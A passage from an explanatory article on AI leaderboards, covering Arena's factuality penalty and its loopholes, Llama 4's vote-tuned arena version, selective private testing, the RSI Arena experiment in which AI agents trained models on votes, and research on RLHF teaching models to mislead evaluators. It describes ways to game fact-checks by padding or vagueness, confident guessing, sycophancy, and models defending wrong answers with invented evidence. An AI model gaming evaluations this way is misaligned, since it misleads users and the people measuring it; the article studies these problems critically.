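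The fact-check produces a result for each audited battle, according to which answers contain checkable claims.

| Checkable claims | Result of the fact-check |
|---|---|
| Both answers make them | The answer with the higher average probability of truth wins, by more if the gap is larger |
| One answer makes them, and they are true on the whole | Tie |
| One answer makes them, and they are false on the whole | The answer with the false claims loses |
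| Neither answer makes any | No result, and only the vote counts |

In this part of the score, a false claim loses to an abstention, but a true claim only ties with one. Arena intends it to capture the harm done by confident errors and leaves it to voters to reward useful answers.

Suppose a visitor asks when the Forth Bridge opened. Model A answers 1882, which is wrong, and model B answers "I don't know." The visitor votes for A, so A scores 1 on the vote. A scores 0 on the fact-check because it made the only claim and that claim was false. If Arena audited every battle, A's combined score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. Had A given the correct year, 1890, the fact-check would have been a tie and A's combined score would have been 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The error lowers A's score by 0.125 even though the visitor never noticed it.

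The rule reverses the incentive of right-or-wrong grading. On a question with a single factual answer, abstaining scores as well in the fact-check as a correct guess and about half a point better than a wrong one. If the other model is right, an abstention or a correct guess ties and a wrong guess loses. If the other model is wrong, an abstention or a correct guess wins and a wrong guess roughly ties.

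Adding this penalty to the earlier illustration shows how confident a model must be for a guess to beat a refusal. The calculation again assumes that Arena audits every battle and that its checkers are right and nearly certain about each claim.

| Share of errors voters catch | Votes alone | With 25% weight on factuality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always guess | 4% |
| 25% | Always guess | 35% |
| 50% | Always guess | 51% |
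| 75% | 32% | 60% |
| 100% | 49% | 67% |

The rule makes the biggest difference when voters catch about half of errors. At that rate, it moves a model from always guessing to guessing only when it is more likely right than wrong. But if voters catch almost no errors, a 25% weight barely discourages guessing, because a guess gains more in votes than it loses in the fact-check.

### Ways around the rule

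Because Arena averages the claims in an answer, a model can offset a false claim with easy true ones. Suppose A replies, "The Forth Bridge is in Scotland. It opened in 1882." If the checkers give the first claim a 0.99 probability of being true and the second 0.03, the average is 0.51. Arena does not define "truthful in aggregate" more precisely, but if it means an average above 0.5, A ties with a model that abstains, whereas A would lose without the first sentence.

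Padding helps against a correct answer too. When both answers make claims, Arena converts the gap between their averages into a result with the formula

result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

Here the gap is A's average minus B's, and T is a constant that Arena chose so that the fact-checks vary about as much as the votes do. Suppose T is 0.1 and B's answer, 1890, gets a probability of 0.97. A scores almost 0 if it gives only the false year. Adding nine easy true claims raises A's average to 0.89 and its score to about 0.32. The visitor gets the same wrong date in a longer answer, and longer answers tend to win votes.

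Arena could close this loophole by counting false claims instead of averaging, but that would penalise long answers that are mostly right. Giving more weight to the claims that answer the question would be fairer, though someone would have to decide which claims those are.

A model can also avoid being marked wrong by being vague, because Arena skips claims that a web search could not settle. A model that doesn't know the date could write a fluent paragraph about the beauty of Victorian engineering, which contains nothing to check. The fact-check treats that answer like an abstention, but a voter may like it much better than "I don't know". Arena also does not explain how it scores "possibly 1882". If that counts as a false claim just as "1882" does, the fact-check gives models no reason to express doubt.

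The simplest trick, making no claims, fails because it loses too many votes. A model that gave a technical refusal to every prompt would never lose a fact-check, but if it tied every one and scored 0.355 on votes, its combined score would be 0.39, about 77 points below an average opponent. Arena has not reported whether any model uses these loopholes. The first two could arise unintentionally, since many models already write long answers.

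### A test that subtracts for wrong answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the company's knowledge test, applies the penalty more directly. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partial answers count as 0. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

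Unlike Arena's fact-check, this test gives a right answer a higher score than an abstention, so a model that declines every question scores 0 and cannot lead the ranking. Padding an answer with extra claims should not help either, because the test grades the answer to a specific question instead of averaging over every claim.

Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The published figures are enough to estimate how often two of these models were wrong, and what they would score under other penalties if their answers stayed the same.

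| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 44 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but it also guesses far more often when it lacks the answer. The ranking depends on the penalty, and the models would tie at about half a point per error. The three-point column is hypothetical, since a model told about a higher penalty might abstain more.

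Models seem to have improved at this kind of test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Even so, the leaders still score around 50.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue that penalising wrong guesses makes the score a better guide to a model's usefulness. They limit this argument to knowledge, because they think a model should never make up a fact but can usefully attempt a new software feature that may not work. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in programming tests too, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. The disagreement matters less if the penalty varies with the task. Code may need only a small penalty because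 a programmer who can run it will find many failures quickly, whereas a reader may never discover that a date is wrong.

### Still an optional view

Arena launched its factuality ranking in July 2026 as an option that is off by default. To see it, visitors must open the leaderboard's filters, click "Corrections" and select "Factuality". At launch, they could not change the 25% weight. Neither Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) nor its separate log of leaderboard changes lists a change to the default up to 27 October, so the ranking was apparently still optional then.

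Kalai and colleagues argue that extra hallucination tests achieve little while the best-known scores reward guessing, because developers compete on those scores. An optional ranking has limited effect on developers for the same reason. A developer who wants first place on the page that most visitors see is still competing for votes alone, and an error that voters miss doesn't lower the model's score there.

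## What happens when developers train toward arena votes?

A developer who wants a higher rank can train a model on votes, or build several versions and release the one that visitors like best. Either method can bring habits that win votes into the product, whether or not they improve the answers. Meta's Llama 4 entry showed how much a version tuned for voters can differ from the one people download. A 2026 study, RSI Arena, recorded what happened when AI agents with access to real votes trained models.

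### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone can download, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an arena score of 1,417 but attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one Meta released. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called this sneaky and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

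The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, which published more than 2,000 of its battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in those battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. AiNews lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models that ranked above it.

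Length and formatting explain only part of the difference. Style control moved the experimental version from second to fifth, still far above the released one. LMArena's later adjustment for emoji and sentiment lowered it further, so a cheerful tone probably helped too. The gap also looks larger in ranks than in scores, because many models in that part of the table had nearly equal scores.

The released version was not a weak model by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time on its capabilities index. The experimental version may have gained most of its votes through its manner of answering, but the ranks don't show whether it also made more factual errors.

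Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality people saw to services that were still setting up the model. His denial does not answer the complaint about the arena, because visitors there write their own questions and a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes without having seen any of those questions.

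LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference, but it did not object to tuning a model for votes. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena promised to update its policies so that evaluations would be fair and reproducible.

Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta presented this as part of an effort to remove political bias and did not mention the arena. The change would help with votes, but probably only slightly, since a model that refuses 3% of all prompts loses about 5 to 7 rating points in Pasch's data.

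### Testing many versions and publishing the best

The experimental Maverick was one of many Meta models in the arena that spring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta models in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Meta could see how each version did, but LMArena published scores only for models that developers made public.

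Choosing the best of several scores gives a result that is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. If a developer measures the ratings of N versions, then

expected value of the highest measured rating > expected value of any one measured rating

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance varies their measured ratings with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest measured rating will average about 20 points above the true rating.

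If the versions also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest measured rating will average about 45 points above the versions' true average. About 9 of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes come in. The other 36 are a real difference in popularity and will last.

The dispute over how much private testing helps is about how far the gains reflect luck or real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and give two results that are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary, and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50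 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

LMArena's figure seems to include only the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes, chance shifts a rating by about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high on average, or a little less once ties are counted. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

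But "better" here means more popular with voters. Suppose one of the 27 versions guesses confidently where the others decline to answer, and voters usually don't notice that it is guessing. Choosing by votes will favour that version, even though nobody trained it to guess, and collecting more votes will not remove its advantage. Nobody has published the error rates of the private versions, so there is no way to tell whether this has happened.

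Singh and colleagues also tested the practice on the real arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't refute the argument that a developer allowed several attempts can publish a lucky score.

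The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the arena. They say only a few favoured developers knew they could test many versions. LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and open to everyone, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

### Training on arena data

Private testing also gives developers the visitors' prompts, which they can train on. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, each on a different mixture of data. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. MMLU is a general knowledge test with fixed answers.

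| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while knowledge stayed about the same. The small drop on MMLU is weak evidence of harm, since the copy trained on the most arena data scored higher than the one trained on a moderate amount.

LMArena points out that no people voted in this experiment. GPT-4o may reward different things than visitors do, as it did in Pasch's comparison of refusals. The copies may also have improved partly by practising on the right kinds of question. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Getting better at common requests helps the people who make them, but it does not make a model better at everything else.

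As concessions, LMArena planned to state explicitly that any developer may test several versions, and to label some scores "provisional". The label would apply if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. This addresses luck but leaves the real differences in popularity, which LMArena did not want to remove. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

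### Ten agents train on real votes

None of this shows how training a model on votes affects its errors and refusals. The closest thing to an experiment is RSI Arena, which Huang and colleagues ran in September and October 2026. Ten AI agents, each running on a different leading model, trained the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. They chose the data and wrote the training code without human help. They were told to build the strongest possible model and were given no instructions about safety.

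After six days, visitors compared the ten assistants in blind battles, at a conference in San Francisco and online. NVIDIA's own assistant, trained from the same base model, joined as a reference. Each agent then received the questions, both answers and the votes from its assistant's battles, which numbered between 213 and 276. It had three more days and up to 500 GPU hours to improve its assistant. A second arena compared the new versions with the same reference.

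With style control, eight of the ten assistants narrowed their gap to the reference, and the median gain was 28 points. The table shows each assistant before and after the second round of training. AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a higher score is better. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score means a safer model.

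| Agent | How it used the battles | Median answer length (tokens) | Gain on the reference | AA-Omniscience | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitated preferred answers | 61 → 508 | +172 | −66.2 → −64.0 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | Imitated preferred answers | 326 → 322 | +98 | −66.5 → −65.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Did not train on them | 342 → 460 | +68 | −61.5 → −57.3 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
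| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 269 → 375 | +60 | −60.5 → −61.3 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preferred against rejected answers | 358 → 382 | +45 | −65.7 → −65.8 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Preferred against rejected answers | 454 → 401 | +10 | −64.8 → −63.5 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 523 → 414 | +9 | −53.5 → −63.3 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Wrote corrected answers | 519 → 305 | +6 | −63.7 → −62.2 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
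| Kimi K3 | Preferred against rejected answers | 394 → 468 | −13 | −45.2 → −49.2 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preferred against rejected answers | 335 → 322 | −14 | −65.0 → −67.0 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

### What the agents learned about length

The longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes in the first arena. Huang and colleagues did not tell the agents this, but some worked it out. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its assistant's standing instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. Another agent used a reward model to choose between versions of its assistant, although by the agent's own measurement the reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

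The assistant trained by DeepSeek's agent changed the most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and it rose from last to third of the ten. Its gap to the reference shrank by 305 points without style control and by 172 with it. Some of the gain was surely deserved, since a 61-token answer often leaves out something the visitor needs.

GPT-6 Astra's agent wrote 76 corrected answers based on the battles instead of copying the ones voters had preferred, and its assistant's median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305. The assistant stayed level with the reference with style control, but without it fell from 21 points behind to 93 behind. A developer who looked only at the raw votes would have concluded that the assistant had become clearly worse, even though its results on standard tests improved.

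Answer length explained only part of the change in scores. Step's assistant gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and Kimi's did worse with longer ones. The agents also used the battles to find real faults, including unfinished answers, repetition and needless refusals. Huang and colleagues found no sign in the agents' recorded actions of attempts to persuade voters or manipulate the arena.

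### Did the models become less accurate?

If voters often miss errors, training on votes should teach models to guess, as the illustrative calculation on guessing suggested. The AA-Omniscience scores do not show this happening generally, since five assistants improved and five got worse. With only 600 questions, chance can easily move a score by 2 or 3 points, and most of the changes were no larger than that.

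The clear exception is GLM's assistant, whose score fell by 9.8 points. Its agent had trained it on 140 answers that voters preferred, repeated 40 times and mixed with general data. But DeepSeek's agent used a similar approach, repeating winning answers 60 times, and its assistant's score rose slightly. Huang and colleagues did not publish separate figures for wrong answers and abstentions, so GLM's assistant may have started guessing more or forgotten some facts.

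The assistants that gained most with voters also tended to do better on this test. The rank correlation between the two changes, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.60. That is just below the 0.65 needed for statistical significance with ten models, but it is some evidence against the idea that votes reward guessing.

The reference model fits that idea better. Without style control, voters in both arenas liked it best, but it scored −72.5 on AA-Omniscience, lower than all the agents' assistants. It beat them on most other knowledge tests, so its low score probably comes from answering questions it should have declined. In the second round, Kimi's assistant had the best score of the ten, −49.2, and the lowest rating. But these two models are the extremes, and across all ten assistants in that round, ratings and AA-Omniscience scores were almost unrelated.

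Another test, BBQ, offers limited evidence about abstention. It asks questions that invite social stereotypes, and when a question gives no basis for choosing between the people it mentions, the right response is that the answer can't be determined. After the second round, MiMo's assistant named a person more often on these questions and got only 44.9% of them right. Its overall BBQ score fell from 84.7 to 56.5. Its agent had trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from the battles, which might have taught it to avoid saying that it didn't know. But the other three assistants trained on such pairs barely changed on BBQ, and MiMo's also did worse with voters.

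After the second round, six assistants scored higher and four scored lower on MASK, an honesty test that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. A model can pass by stating something false that it believes, so the scores are weak evidence about factual errors.

Broader ability hardly changed. Across 12 standard tests, the median assistant closed another 2% of the gap between the base model and the reference. Changes in test scores and changes in ratings had a rank correlation of −0.19, indistinguishable from zero. The test scores also partly reflect format. MiniMax's assistant declined the most, largely because many of its answers no longer ended with the line the scoring program looks for.

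### Did fewer refusals make the models less safe?

The refusal penalty gives developers a reason to make models refuse less, and a crude way to do that is to make them comply with everything. DeepSeek's agent instead added an instruction never to refuse a harmless request, and its assistant's harmful-compliance score still fell from 12.2 to 1.2. The assistants trained by Gemini and Muse also became safer on this measure, but still gave far more harmful help than the reference, which scored 1.0.

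MiniMax's assistant had the largest change on StrongREJECT, from 2.6 to 24.5. MiniMax's agent did not train on the votes, so this change does not show that votes erode safety. The agent's second round of training used the assistant's own answers to public prompts and mathematics problems. Further training of any kind can weaken a model's refusals if nobody checks them, and the agents' instructions gave them no reason to check.

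Safety results also depend on the test. On FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety, DeepSeek's assistant became riskier, with its score rising from 32.4 to 38.0. Astra's and GLM's became safer by more than 5 points.

### An experiment without a control group

MiniMax's assistant also gained 68 points on the reference, more than twice the median, without training on its battles. This makes it hard to credit the votes for the other assistants' gains. All ten agents had three extra days and more computing time, which alone might have produced better assistants. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate the effect of the feedback. A control group could have had the same time and computing time but no battles, or battles with the votes shuffled.

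The eight-out-of-ten count is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all ten gaps depend on the same reference model's rating. If chance made that rating too high in the first arena, all ten gaps looked too wide and would tend to narrow the second time. The average gap shrank by 44 points, but the margin of error on the reference's first rating was about 100 points either way, so chance error in that one rating could account for the whole average gain.

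Comparisons among the ten assistants do not have this problem, so the finding that DeepSeek's assistant rose from last place to third is more reliable. But apart from MiniMax's, the three assistants that gained most on the reference were the three that had started lowest and had the most room to improve. Each agent also trained its assistant only once, so another run might have produced different results.

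### Training that makes errors harder to catch

An older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), tested whether models' errors became harder for people to spot after training, which RSI Arena did not test for the new assistants. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The answers were either computer programs or responses to questions about long reading passages.

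The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. In the reading task, the trained models learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. In the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple checks people tried.

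The models were small and are now obsolete, and people judged answers one at a time instead of comparing two. Still, the experiment compared the same models before and after training, so it gives better evidence about causes than arena votes can. It also suggests that the problem can reinforce itself, because if training lowers the share of errors that people catch, guessing wins more votes in the next round.

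### What developers have said since

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to agree with people. According to FXStreet (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on user feedback, which weakened the main reward that had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI had released the update despite warning signs from its own qualitative assessments, a decision it later called wrong. The feedback came from ChatGPT's users, not arena voters, but both kinds record whether the person asking liked the answer.

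In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, reported by The Decoder, Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg sidelined Meta's entire generative AI organisation as a result, according to Small (2026), *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and openly criticised Meta's new AI leadership, but his description of the benchmarks matches Meta's own announcement, which had credited the arena score to a separate version of Llama 4.

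Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came from a new research unit in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it scored close to the leading models in Meta's published tests, and mentioned the earlier manipulation. Three months later, Muse Spark fell sharply in Arena's factuality audit. Preference and accuracy are only weakly related in general, so this fall does not show that Meta had tuned the model for votes.
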